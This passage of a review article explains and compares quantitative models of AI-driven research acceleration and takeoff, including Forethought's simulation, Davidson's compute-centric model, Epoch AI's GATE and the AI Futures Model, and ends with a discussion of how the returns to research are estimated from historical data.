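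| AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Thirty years of progress in one year would require a radically new approach to AI, because it is far above even the highest ceiling in the simulation. Growth in compute would add to all these figures.

Forethought also tried two variants. In the first, developers use part of each software gain to shorten training runs, which barely changes the results. In the second, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before full automation. This raises the chance of ten years' progress in one year to 32%, presumably because this variant starts further from the limits and with a higher r.

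### How much the inputs support

Critics object that the paper's formal method makes its forecast look better supported than it is. The estimates of the initial speed-up rely partly on a survey of five AI researchers. Asked directly how much faster overall AI progress would become, they gave answers from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. When they estimated the sources of the speed-up separately, the mean rose to 14. Forethought converts these means into software speed-ups of 10 and 28 times but settles on a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements.

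Forethought's estimate of r starts from Epoch AI's finding that training efficiency in computer vision doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the research workforce. Two adjustments, for gains in capability and post-training, raise the figure to 4. Three more, for fixed compute, a fixed scale of hardware and worsening returns, lower it to 1.2. Several of these adjustments are larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold of 1.

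The estimated distance to the limits has the weakest support. Forethought estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about $10^{24}$ operations and assumes that training the first fully automated researcher takes about $10^{28}$. Matching human efficiency would then require a $10^4$-fold improvement, with a range of $10^2$ to $10^6$. Forethought also estimates possible gains beyond the brain's efficiency, such as 3 to 300 times from better teaching material and 3 to 30 times from a better learning algorithm. Multiplying all the high guesses for these further gains gives $10^{14}$, which Forethought cuts to $10^{10}$ because it seems extreme and may count some gains twice. Including the gain from matching human efficiency, the total range is $10^6$ to $10^{16}$. By comparison, Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold gain for GPT-2 since 2019.

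Davidson replies that rough estimates still provide some information. Ten years of progress would require a gain of about $10^{10}$, more than many technologies have ever achieved, so it is reasonable to think it unlikely. He also argues that other people can see and replace the assumptions in a precise model, unlike those in an intuitive forecast. The paper calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warns readers not to trust more than one significant figure.

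This is a good defence of building the model, but it doesn't make the probabilities more reliable. If progress continued at its initial pace, three years of AI progress in one year would need a sixfold speed-up of software, and ten years would need a twentyfold speed-up. The chosen distribution gives speed-ups of at least those sizes a 60% and a 17% chance, almost the same as the simulated 57% and 18%. Runs that speed up and runs that slow down happen to offset each other, so the headline figures are close to what the guess about the initial speed-up implies on its own.

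### Growth spurts

The simulation also treats software as a single quantity, so the returns to improving it can only fall smoothly. Real AI systems depend on many algorithms, and AI may be much better at improving some than others. This unevenness produces the temporary growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

In their example, a system needs two processes, and their computing costs add up. Since efficiency is the inverse of cost,

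$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1}+\frac{1}{A_2}.$$

Suppose two processes each initially use 50 units of compute. If AI makes the second one a hundred times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so the whole system becomes only 1.98 times as efficient. Another hundredfold improvement to the second process would save less than half a unit.

The effect on the feedback loop depends on the second process's share of total cost, c, which is also the elasticity of overall efficiency with respect to $A_2$. When the second process accounts for nearly all the cost, almost all of any gain in $A_2$ carries over to overall efficiency. As the second process's cost falls, c falls too, and the loop weakens because the better algorithm does less to make AI more capable and growth in $A_2$ contributes less to growth in $A$.

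For example, suppose a 1% rise in $A_2$ directly makes further improvements to it 0.8% faster, and a 1% rise in overall efficiency makes them another 1% faster through more capable AI. Overall efficiency then accelerates if

$$0.8 + c - (1-c) > 1,$$

where the last term on the left is the rate at which c itself falls. This requires c to be above 60%. A spurt that begins when the second process takes 90% of the compute therefore ends while it still takes more than half.

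A spurt can also end because an algorithm is close to its own limit. A new one can begin if AI learns to improve the process that has become the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most on tasks where people can check results with few resources, such as making models run more efficiently, and less with new model architectures, which take many resources to test.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

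Even without such bottlenecks, an acceleration might be limited to the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, better algorithms also improve the broad capabilities that raise economic output, but those broad capabilities aren't part of the feedback loop.

Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much each algorithmic gain improves them. With m = 1.2, a tenfold rise in $A$ makes its growth rate 1.58 times as high. If a 1% gain in $A$ now raises broad capability by only half as much as before, broad capability grows at 0.79 times its earlier rate, so its growth slows even though the algorithms accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues use the term superelasticity for how the elasticity of broad capability with respect to $A$ responds to $A$ itself. In this example, broad capabilities accelerate only if the elasticity falls by less than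 0.2% for each 1% rise in $A$.

A shortage of good training data could weaken pass-through. More compute might be enough for AI to surpass people at optimising algorithms, where a computer can score each attempt, but not at practical work for which good data are scarce. This split is a simplification, because much of mathematics and programming is also easy to check. A narrow acceleration would probably include that work too, and the gains might eventually spread further.

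### The apple-picking model

Forethought's simulation starts once AI can do everything a human researcher can. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) covers an earlier stage, when AI agents make real improvements on their own but can't replace researchers. It treats the possible improvements to an algorithm as apples on a tree. People can reach every apple but need time to find them. Agents search more cheaply but can reach only the lower apples.

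If agents can reach a share h of the apples, the share still on the tree is

$$h\,e^{-(u+v)} + (1-h)\,e^{-u}.$$

Here u is the amount of searching by people and v is the amount by agents. Each equals spending multiplied by the rate at which that spending finds apples. Agents reduce only the first term.

Suppose agents can reach 60% of the apples. On an untouched tree they quickly overtake people, but people eventually pass them because the agents always leave 40%. If people have already searched until 37% remain, agents can bring this down to about 15%. Fewer apples are left this time because people have already picked some of the high ones. With v = 3, a run of agents on this second tree picks about 21% of the original apples, but an identical second run picks only 1%. In this model, even if one agent is worth a week of human work, two agents may not be worth two weeks.

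The best strategy is to pay for agents first and then switch to people. If agents find apples ten times as fast per dollar, a company should switch once they have picked about 93% of the apples they can reach. Each further unit of human effort then removes the same proportion of the remaining apples as it would have without agents, so the agents provide a one-time gain but don't change the subsequent rate of progress.

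Cunningham and Shetty therefore predict that progress will jump with each new generation of agents, then face rapidly diminishing returns. Models in which AI multiplies researchers' productivity, or adds to the number of researchers, instead predict a lasting acceleration. Total progress might look smooth in either case, because companies release new models often, human discoveries create new opportunities for agents, and AI helps people with their own work.

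One jump can lead to another if better algorithms let the next generation reach higher. Suppose agents that reach one centimetre higher find enough new apples to add 1.2 centimetres to their successors' reach. The gain then grows with each generation. Higher up, where apples are sparser, the same extra centimetre might add only 0.8 centimetres, and the gains would fade. Whether self-improvement can sustain itself therefore depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the agents' current reach, which nobody knows.

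There is good evidence that agents make real improvements. In June 2025, Google reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent, had found a 23% speedup for an important piece of the software that trains its Gemini models. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on a small training program for about two days. It tried around 700 changes, and the roughly 20 that worked cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy had not found these improvements himself, but he didn't consider them groundbreaking research.

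Some evidence suggests that agents can reach only the easier improvements. In a public competition to train a GPT-2-sized model as fast as possible, contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. AI systems helped with four recent records. Two of their contributions saved about 1% each by making the code more efficient, whereas Muon, a training method invented by people, saved 21% and was later used to train far larger models. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents progress faster than people at first but then level off, roughly as the model predicts.

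Most of these examples show what agents found, rather than what they would still have missed with more time. They also predate April 2026, and the model predicts that stronger agents will reach higher, so old failures are weak evidence about new systems. Even the size of one jump is uncertain, since Cunningham and Shetty estimate the agents' contribution to a well-studied problem at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another.

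The model also leaves out the cost of experiments, and it assumes that people search at random instead of going straight to the harder improvements that agents can't make. But its central prediction is easy to test. If an agent runs twice on the same program, the second run should achieve much less than the first, and the gap should be smaller if a person works on the program between runs.

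## Three simulation models compared

The equations so far can be solved by hand or in a short spreadsheet. Forecasting a date requires combining most of them with assumptions about how much companies will invest and how quickly AI will take over tasks. No formula solves the combined system, so a computer has to calculate the results step by step. Tom Davidson, Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project have each released a simulation model of this kind since 2023. All three models use some form of Jones's research equation. They differ in which other quantities respond to better AI and which follow a path the modeller chose in advance.

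### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%. Davidson weights each task by how much people earned from it in 2020. A task counts as automatable only if organisations could profitably hand it to AI within about a year and there are enough chips to replace everyone who does it. The full version of the study, *Takeoff speeds report*, gives the example of an AI system that can do half of all tasks but automates almost nothing because the world can run only one copy.

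The model measures AI progress by the effective compute, C, of the largest training run:

$$C = A\times H\times D.$$

A is the software level, H is the number of operations that a dollar buys, and D is the number of dollars spent on the run. Effective compute is measured in operations using the algorithms of 2020, so an operation with algorithms twice as good counts as two. Because effective compute is the product of A, H and D, its growth rate is the sum of theirs. If spending grows at 30% a year and the other two at 40% each, compounded continuously, effective compute grows at 110% a year. At that rate, it about triples every year and takes nearly 13 years to grow a millionfold.

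Effective compute then determines which tasks AI can do. Davidson's best guess was that AI would need $10^{32}$ operations to do 20% of tasks and $10^{36}$ to do all of them, a ten-thousandfold gap, though he called the evidence weak. GPT-3, a language model, took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about 90,000-fold.Aside from language models, human brain sizes give a smaller estimate. A 10% larger brain goes with about five extra IQ points, so a tenfold larger brain might add 120, enough to cross the gap. If a tenfold larger model needs a hundred times as much compute to train, the gap is a hundredfold. Davidson considered gaps from tenfold to 100-million-fold plausible.

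Investment follows a schedule in which budgets start to grow faster once AI can automate 6% of tasks and the world "wakes up" to its value. Human effort then grows by 25% a year in software research and 17% in hardware research, while world spending on AI chips doubles about every three years. From historical data, Davidson estimated r, the number of times software or hardware doubles for each doubling of cumulative research, at 1.25 for software and five for hardware. Hardware still speeds up slowly at first, because cumulative hardware research had been growing by only about 5% a year. After annual spending switches to 17% growth, the growth rate of the cumulative total takes around eight years to exceed 10%.

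Without help from AI, effective compute grows about fivefold a year while companies move a growing share of the world's chips to the largest training run, and about 2.5-fold a year after that share stops growing. At those rates, crossing the gap takes about eight years. In a more careful simulation with additional bottlenecks, it takes about 12 years.

AI help enters through the task model, with an elasticity of substitution, σ, of two thirds. If AI takes over a share f of the tasks in research or production, people move to the remaining ones, and the total rises by a factor of at least

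$$\frac{1}{1-f}\qquad\text{and at most}\qquad \frac{1}{(1-f)^3}.$$

Automating 20% of tasks therefore multiplies research by between 1.25 and 2, and automating half of them multiplies it by between 2 and 8, depending on how many copies of the AI the world can run. Some tasks also need equipment that neither people nor AI can replace, which in software research is compute for experiments. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AI labour without any new equipment would raise world output about sixfold and the speed of hardware research about a hundredfold. With AI's help, the best-guess simulation crosses the gap in about five years instead of 12.

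Davidson was unsure about nearly every input, so he also used 10,000 runs with randomly drawn values. Epoch AI coded the model and ran the simulations (*An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*). The median takeoff lasts 2.9 years, with a tenth of runs under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5. The median is shorter than the best guess partly because Davidson discarded any draw in which AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, which mostly removed draws with wide gaps.

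The next table gives the median doubling times, in years, as full automation approaches.

| Years before full automation | Operations per dollar | Software | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 21.1 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Most of the acceleration comes in the last two years. Davidson thought output grew too fast, because the model has no delay between developing an AI system and using it throughout the economy.

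The training requirement for full automation affects the speed of takeoff most, followed by the size of the gap, the parallel-work exponent λ, and the returns to software research. A larger gap between the requirements for automating 20% of tasks and all tasks makes takeoff last longer but brings full automation sooner. Suppose full automation always needs $10^{36}$ operations. If the gap is a millionfold instead of ten-thousandfold, AI can do 20% of tasks at $10^{30}$ operations instead of $10^{32}$, so it starts to help with research much earlier.

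Davidson's dates are now outdated. His median for full automation was 2043, but it moved to late 2033 when he lowered the median training requirement from about $10^{36}$ to about $10^{31}$ operations, although the equations were the same. He also assumed that software for general AI doubled every two and a half years, which he called conservative at the time. The trend cited in World Commerce Review implies a doubling in under eight months. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), both compute and algorithms improved faster than Davidson expected, and with newer data his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

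Later work has replaced different parts of the model. Davidson's 2025 software-only simulation covers the period after full automation, and his 2026 paper with Halperin, Houlden and Korinek derives a threshold for the feedback loops. The other two simulations compared here change how investment responds to AI and how the model estimates the requirements for automation.

### GATE: investment as a choice

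Davidson's model assumes that companies invest more once AI becomes useful. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) instead calculates investment from its future returns. An imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption, chips, other capital, and research on software and hardware. The planner chooses the allocations that maximize the value people get from consumption over time, with later consumption discounted. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance how AI will develop.

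The research equations are Jones's, with spending in place of researchers:

$$g_A=\theta_A A^{-\beta_A}I_A^{\lambda_A},\qquad g_H=\theta_H H^{-\beta_H}I_H^{\lambda_H}.$$

$I_A$ and $I_H$ are the yearly research budgets for software and hardware, and the θs are constants. (The paper writes S for A and φ for β.)

AI researchers have no separate term in these equations. AI speeds up research by raising output, which makes larger budgets affordable. This matters for the explosion threshold. When research input grows with output, the condition in the three-equation model is f(1 + r) > 1. With two technologies it becomes

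$$f\,(1+r_A+r_H)>1,$$

where f is AI's share of the work in production, if spending shares stay constant and tasks combine as in a Cobb–Douglas function. Using Davidson's estimates of 1.25 and 5, f would have to exceed only 14%. But because all the feedback runs through production, the equations can't represent an AI system that does most software research while the rest of the economy barely uses it, which is exactly the case that worries people who expect a software-only explosion.

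*GATE* models compute in more detail than the three-equation model does. Chips wear out quickly, and better chip designs improve only newly bought chips, while better software also gets more out of the chips already in use. Suppose the world has chips worth 100 units of compute and would normally add 50 this year. If software becomes twice as efficient, all 150 units do the work of 300. If instead each dollar buys twice as much compute, the new chips supply 100 units and the total is 200.

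Effective compute has two uses. Training adds to the largest training run, which determines the tasks AI can do. Running the trained system determines how much work AI does on those tasks. The two can partly replace each other, because a system often solves harder problems if it has longer to think:

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_T\,\iota^{1/\tau}.$$

Here $C_T$ is the effective compute used in training, ι is how many times more computing the system may use on a task, and τ is how many factors of ten of extra computing on a task match one factor of ten of training compute. (*GATE* calls τ m.) Evidence indicates that τ is between 1 and 2. At τ = 2, a system trained with $10^{30}$ operations that can use a hundred times as much computing on a task is as capable as one trained with $10^{31}$. Extra computing on a task can substitute for training compute only up to a few factors of ten, after which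 harder tasks need a larger training run. Easy tasks use no extra computing, since the planner allocates it only where it helps.

*GATE* treats training as continuous instead of as separate runs. The justification is that training compute grows so fast that the most recent additions dominate. If it triples every year, for example, the last year accounts for two thirds of the total. This is a reasonable approximation for the amount of compute, but it removes the generation time, so *GATE* can't show the delays that would rule out a singularity in a model with training cycles.

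Adjustment costs slow the investment loop. Buying twice as many chips in a year costs more than twice as much, because chip factories and their suppliers can't expand smoothly. Suppose the cost is proportional to the square of the amount bought. Ten units bought in one year cost 100, but five units in each of two years cost 50 in total. A planner who foresees a use for ten units will therefore start buying early, so investment rises before AI has done much, and rises less abruptly than it would if chips had a fixed price.

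Other parts of *GATE* prevent growth from accelerating forever, even if the feedback loops speed it up for a while. Hardware and software efficiency both have physical ceilings, and waste heat limits total usable compute. Production can also require an input in fixed supply, such as land.

*GATE* is more a tool for exploring scenarios than a single forecast. It lists several parameters as crucial, including the requirements for full automation, how well AI can replace human work, the returns to research, adjustment costs and hardware limits. According to the AI Futures Project, its median settings predict AI that can do all tasks in 2034. That is nine years earlier than Davidson's original median but later than most of the range his model gives with updated inputs.

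The paper also lists what the model leaves out. It has no productivity growth from research unrelated to AI. It also doesn't include training data, so it can't show what happens if good data run out. Algorithmic progress is a single number that doesn't depend on the size of the training run. The set of tasks is fixed, although real economies invent new ones, and the model doesn't distinguish between manual and cognitive tasks, so it can't predict which kind AI will automate first. It covers only two extremes for displaced workers, in which they either all move smoothly to tasks that AI can't do or all leave the workforce permanently.

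The most important of these simplifications is probably the planner. The model uses one to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how the markets for chips and algorithms work. But a planner with perfect foresight invests what would be best for people, which may be very different from what competing companies invest when they don't know whether the next system will pay for itself. One optional setting makes the planner uncertain about how much compute automation requires, which may lower investment. Another makes it ignore some of the wider benefits of research, which systematically lowers investment. Neither setting represents a race, in which companies might invest more than a planner would.

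### The curve behind AI 2027

Davidson and *GATE* both estimate the compute required for full automation partly by comparison with the human brain. The AI Futures Project extrapolates benchmark results instead. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, with a timelines model that predicted when AI would become a superhuman coder. A superhuman coder is a system as productive as a leading AI company would be if it had 30 times as many coders, each as good as its best one and 30 times as fast.

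The simpler version of that model starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can reliably complete. It extends the trend until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder, and lets the user choose whether each doubling takes the same time as the last or less.

This choice can matter more than the required horizon. Suppose AI's horizon is two hours today and the next doubling takes five months. The table gives the number of months until AI reaches longer horizons.

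| Required horizon | Equal doubling times | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 50 | 33 |
| 100 work-years | 83 | 41 |
| Tasks of any length | Never | 50 |

The last column contains no feedback. AI doesn't help with research, and nobody needs to build more chips. The horizon becomes infinite after 50 months because the series 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … adds up to 50. The starting point also has little effect on the accelerating curve. If the horizon were only two minutes today, reaching a work-year would take eight months longer on that curve, compared with 30 months longer on the exponential one.

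The computational physicist titotal (2025) examined the model's code and reasoning in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. Much of the critique concerns this curve, according to *The practical value of flawed models*. Its author agrees that nothing adequate justified the curve's shape, and had already set the probability of accelerating growth to roughly zero when trying out the code. A forecast from such a curve partly restates the assumption about its shape. The model also contains a separate term for AI speeding up research, but an early forecast date doesn't show that this term is responsible.

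By the project's own figures, with all other settings at their medians, the accelerating curve gives a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the exponential curve gives one in September 2028. The assumed acceleration therefore accounts for 20 months, but it doesn't explain why the exponential version was also so early.

Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, checked the critique for errors before titotal published it and had already released an updated model. titotal thought the update answered some of the objections but not most. The authors replied that their model was imperfect but still the "least bad" one available, and that publishing it let others find its flaws. A third commentator, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, thought much of the dispute was about how closely a model has to match past data, and that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match.

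A short record can't settle the shape of the curve, however good the fit, so the case for acceleration needs another basis. The authors argue mainly from the meaning of a time horizon. If AI eventually outperforms people at tasks of every length, its horizon must be infinite, and an exponential never reaches infinity. The horizon must therefore grow faster than exponentially at some point.

This is a good argument that the horizon can't keep growing exponentially all the way to such a system. But it doesn't establish when growth will stop being exponential or how gradual the change will be, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that it could be sudden. The argument also doesn't address Ord's objection that an infinite horizon would mean only perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the benchmark.

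### Coding and research taste in the AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the project replaced the AI 2027 model with one that covers both the arrival of automated coding and the takeoff afterwards. With median settings, the forecast date for the superhuman coder moves from January 2027 to December 2031. The project attributes about two years of this five-year delay to a smaller effect of AI on research before full automation. It attributes about one year each to slower growth in compute and staff, the inclusion of compute for experiments, and new parameter estimates.

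The two-year change corrects a mistake that titotal's main objection doesn't cover. The older model implicitly assumed that software never gets harder to improve (β = 0), so any speed-up from AI raised software's growth rate permanently. It also overestimated how much early systems would speed up research. It assumed that a system halfway to a superhuman coder, measured in factors of effective compute, would provide half of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale. If a superhuman coder made research nine times as fast, a system halfway there would make it three times as fast. The new model assumes a smaller speed-up from these early systems, and part of the difference comes from fixing a bug.

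The new model distinguishes between two skills. Coding determines how quickly a company can set up experiments. Research taste is the ability to choose research directions, select experiments and learn from their results. Effective compute improves both skills, which in turn make software improve faster. Compute and human staff follow paths set outside the model.

A run has three stages:

1. AI becomes an automated coder, able to replace a company's whole coding staff using 5% of its compute. The model dates this by extending METR's time horizon, but as a function of effective compute, so slower growth in compute delays it and AI help with research brings it forward.
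2. AI becomes a superhuman researcher, with taste as good as the best human researcher's. The time this takes depends on how good its taste was when it learned to code, how quickly its taste improves, and how much faster coding speeds up research.
3. AI improves itself without human researchers, on the way to superintelligence. The authors define this as being twice as far above the best person as the best person is above the median professional. If the best person is three standard deviations above the median, a superintelligence is nine above it.

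In the third stage, more coding helps less and less because the company has a limited number of chips for experiments. Better taste continues to help because it makes each experiment more informative. The paper therefore examines whether better taste could sustain acceleration without any gains from coding or additional chips.

A simplified version of the loop shows how this works. Let T be how many times AI's taste multiplies the value of each experiment, and suppose that

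$$g_A \propto T A^{-\beta},\qquad T\propto A^{\mu}.$$

The exponent μ is the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles, which on fixed chips is the same as a doubling of software. Taste therefore takes 1/μ software doublings to double. Over that period the growth rate of software is multiplied by $2^{1-\beta/\mu}$, so the next doubling of research speed takes

$$b = 2^{\beta/\mu-1}$$

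times as long as the last. The loop accelerates if μ is greater than β. This is the familiar condition r > 1, with taste in place of the number of AI researchers.

In the median case, μ is 0.248 and β is 0.315, so b is about 1.2 and each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. Taste doubles only once for every four doublings of software, so each software doubling takes just 5% longer than the last and the loop is close to exponential growth. Small changes in either exponent would make it accelerate.

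The AI 2027 takeoff model assumed b was about 0.7. In the new model, 38% of simulations have a b below 1, and 17% are at least as fast as the old assumption. The estimate of μ is based on how quickly AI systems have moved through the human range on other measures, since nobody has measured research taste directly over time.

Takeoff speeds vary widely between runs. With Lifland's settings, 26% of runs get from an automated coder to superintelligence in less than a year and 43% in less than three years, so the median takes longer than three. In some runs, takeoff finishes within months of AI automating all research, while in others it stalls until more chips are available. A January 2026 correction to the comparison with AI 2027 made the takeoff slightly slower. Fast takeoffs tend to come early in this model, partly because the authors assume that systems which quickly get better at coding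 also quickly get better at research taste. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, is unsure about this pattern because companies will have accumulated far more compute if automation arrives later, which could make a late takeoff very fast.

Lifland and Kokotajlo both adjusted the model's results using their own judgement. With Lifland's settings, the median date for the automated coder is late 2030, but he moved his own forecast to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of data. He also adjusted towards a faster takeoff, raising the chance of superintelligence within three years of an automated coder from 43% to 60%. Kokotajlo trusts the model less for takeoff than for timelines, and thinks that disputes about how to model takeoff matter more than new evidence about the parameters.

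The arrival date still depends heavily on the shape of the horizon curve. Kokotajlo reports that with his settings, an exponential curve delays the automated coder by five years, to 2034. If the horizon doubles every four months, as it had recently, an exponential curve gives 2030. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that a single parameter, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last, could move the date from 2028 to 2049. The note suggests that time horizon is probably too poorly defined to determine this parameter, and favours direct measures of how much AI speeds up work. Kokotajlo would also prefer to extrapolate such a measure, if anyone had collected it regularly for several years.

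The new model therefore only partly answers titotal's objection. It corrects the research feedback and makes the effect of the assumed curve explicit, but the curve is still an assumption and can outweigh everything else in the model. The curve matters much less for takeoff, because once AI can do all the coding, the results no longer depend on the time horizon and depend on research taste instead.

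### Which loops each model contains

The table shows which links each model includes, fixes in advance or omits.

| Link | Davidson | GATE | AI Futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up software research | Included, task by task | Only through larger research budgets | Included, through coding and taste |
| AI speeds up hardware research | Included, task by task | Only through larger research budgets | Omitted |
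| AI raises output, which pays for chips | Output responds, but spending shares follow a schedule | Included, with optimal investment | Omitted, since compute follows a fixed path |
| Software research needs compute for experiments | Included | No separate term | Included |
| Better research taste improves software | No separate term | No separate term | Included |
| AI speeds up research outside AI | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
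| Data for training | Omitted | Omitted | Assumed to keep pace with algorithms |

The models' headline numbers measure different periods. Davidson's three-year takeoff ends when AI can do all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures takeoff starts when AI can do all the coding at one company, probably before Davidson's endpoint, and ends at superintelligence, well after it. *GATE* tracks the whole economy and has no corresponding period. According to the AI Futures Project, neither Davidson nor *GATE* claims to describe the period after full automation well.

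Where the periods overlap, the models disagree. Davidson expected less than a year between AI that can do all cognitive tasks and superintelligence, and thought it more likely than not that software could keep accelerating on its own. In the AI Futures Model, that probability is 38%. Davidson reasoned that AI would multiply the labour in software research more than tenfold, and his estimate of r for software was 1.25, just above the threshold. The AI Futures Project thinks that extra labour soon runs short of experiments. Acceleration in its model therefore has to come from taste, for which the median value of μ/β is 0.79, just below the threshold. So the two forecasts differ mainly in how much plentiful AI labour can contribute when chips are scarce, which economists who estimate σ also disagree about.

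The hardware and investment loops explain another part of the difference. In Davidson's simulations, operations per dollar double every few months by the last year before full automation. In the AI Futures Model, AI never affects chips. Lifland considers this omission a reason to expect faster takeoffs than his model predicts, and it accounts for much of his increase from 43% to 60%. He thinks that even if taste alone can't sustain acceleration, automated hardware research and a growing economy could bring superintelligence within three years. *GATE* includes the investment loop but gives AI no direct role in research, so growth takes off only after ordinary work is widely automated.

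A halt to chip production would therefore have different effects in the three models. Davidson's model would lose its hardware and investment feedback loops. Its software research would still have AI labour, but only a limited supply of experiments. In *GATE*, software could improve only as fast as research budgets allowed. The AI Futures Model would keep its main feedback loop, but in the median case progress would gradually slow.

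The dates depend much less on the feedback loops. Davidson's median moved by about a decade when he changed only the training requirement, and METR's range of 21 years for the AI Futures Model comes from one parameter of the horizon curve. Similar dates from two of these models are therefore weak evidence that the models agree about feedback.

Agreement among the models is also uninformative where they all omit the same factor. None of them treats data as a separate input that could run short, and Lifland expects that including it would delay automation somewhat. Davidson's model ignores the time needed to train and deploy each system, and *GATE* treats training as continuous. The AI Futures Model assumes that compute for experiments will be the bottleneck, so Kokotajlo wants to examine limits on the speed of sequential research steps. If long training runs or slow experiments limit progress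 instead, the fastest takeoffs in all three models would be too fast.

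## Estimating the parameters from data

In most of the models so far, a modest change in the returns to research, r, turns slowing growth into explosive growth. Modellers estimate r from the history of human research because AI hasn't yet done enough research by itself to provide the data.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

The usual method starts from the balanced growth path of Jones's equation, on which a technology grows r times as fast as the research input, R. Rearranging this gives

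$$r=\frac{g_A}{g_R}.$$

A simple estimate of r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. If efficiency grows by 30% a year and research input by 20%, r is 1.5. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) accept this ratio for rough estimates in *Estimating Idea Production*, their survey of the available methods. For the US economy between 1948 and 2014, the ratio is 1.41% divided by 5.15%, or 0.27. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues used a related method in 2020 and got 0.32, or a β of 3.1 if λ is 1. For chips, Jones reports growth of 35% a year and an 18-fold rise in research effort since the early 1970s. If that rise took about four decades, effort grew by roughly 7% a year and r is about 5, which is where the β of 0.2 for hardware comes from.

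The ratio equals r only if both growth rates have been steady for a long time. Suppose a field has λ = β = 1, so its true r is 1, and its workforce grows by 10% a year. After a sudden influx of people, its software is improving by 40% a year, far above the long-run rate of 10%. Software growth will fall to 18% after five years and 14% after ten. Dividing average software growth over those ten years by the workforce's 10% growth gives an estimate of 2.1 for r.

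Real data can mislead by at least as much. The efficiency of the chess program Stockfish grew by 55% a year between 2013 and 2024, while the number of tests its developers ran each day grew by 23%, a ratio of 2.4. Erdil and colleagues also fitted Jones's equation to 255 measurements of Stockfish's efficiency. Their version allows for random variation and sudden jumps, such as the one in 2020 when Stockfish adopted a neural network. The best fit has λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, so r is 0.83, about a third of the simple ratio and on the other side of 1. (With a standard error of 0.15, the true value could still be 1.)

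A second problem is deciding what counts as research input. A new field's leading teams start small, so they usually grow much faster than the wider community whose ideas they use. If efficiency grows by 50% a year, leading teams by 50% and the wider community by 20%, r is 1 when measured against the leading teams and 2.5 when measured against the wider community. Leaving out an input also changes the estimate. Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year while a company's staff doubles. Counting only staff gives an r of 1.6. Including compute, which grows 3.3-fold a year and takes two thirds of the research budget, lowers r to 1.1.

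Longer records may not separate λ from β either. In the data of Bloom and colleagues, productivity and research input rose together so closely (a correlation of 0.974) that 66 years of observations are worth only about three for separating the two. Erdil and colleagues couldn't rule out that λ is zero, which would mean that more research input has no effect on productivity. Although that is implausible, their result means that the figure of 0.32 for the US economy, on which several estimates of explosive growth rely, depends on assuming that the equation and the input measure are right.

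Causation can also run the other way. If a field looks promising, more people join it, and its progress will then appear to result from the increase in people.

The table lists the estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets where they exist. The range for Forethought instead shows the outer limits of its distribution.

| Technology | Measure of research input | r from growth rates | r after fitting or adjustment |
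|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | Research spending divided by wages | 0.27 | 0.25 to 0.32 |
| Chips | Research effort | About 5 | – |
| Stockfish | Tests per day | 2.4 | 0.83 |
| Linear programming | Authors of papers | 1.5 | 1.1 (0.2–3.1) |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.45 | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.7 | 1.6 (0.5–3.7) |
| Solvers for logic problems | Authors of papers | 4.2 | 3.5 (1.3–6.9) |
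| AI software, Eth and Davidson | Human researchers | – | 0.5 to 2 |
| AI software, Forethought | Human researchers | 1.4 | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) |
| Language models, Cunningham and colleagues | Staff and compute | 1 | – |

The four rows based on author counts use very little data. For each field, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress, such as a doubling of efficiency every nine months in computer vision. They combined it with a deliberately vague starting assumption that put r anywhere between 0.03 and 37. One observation narrows this range a lot, but it isn't enough to test whether the equation fits the field.

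### From other software to language models

Measured progress in AI software varies widely between tasks. Eth and Davidson report that training efficiency doubled every 16 months for image recognition, every four to six months for translation, and every 25 days for the video game Dota. They give most weight to language models, whose training efficiency doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The cost of running a language model of a given ability halved about every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They settle on a doubling time of six months for both training and running efficiency, which means that each quadruples every year. At that rate, r is 2 if research input doubles every year and 1.3 if it triples, so the estimate of r depends as much on the growth of the input as on the growth of the output.

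The median r of 1.2 in Forethought's simulation comes from these steps:

| Adjustment | r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision, training efficiency only | 1.4 |
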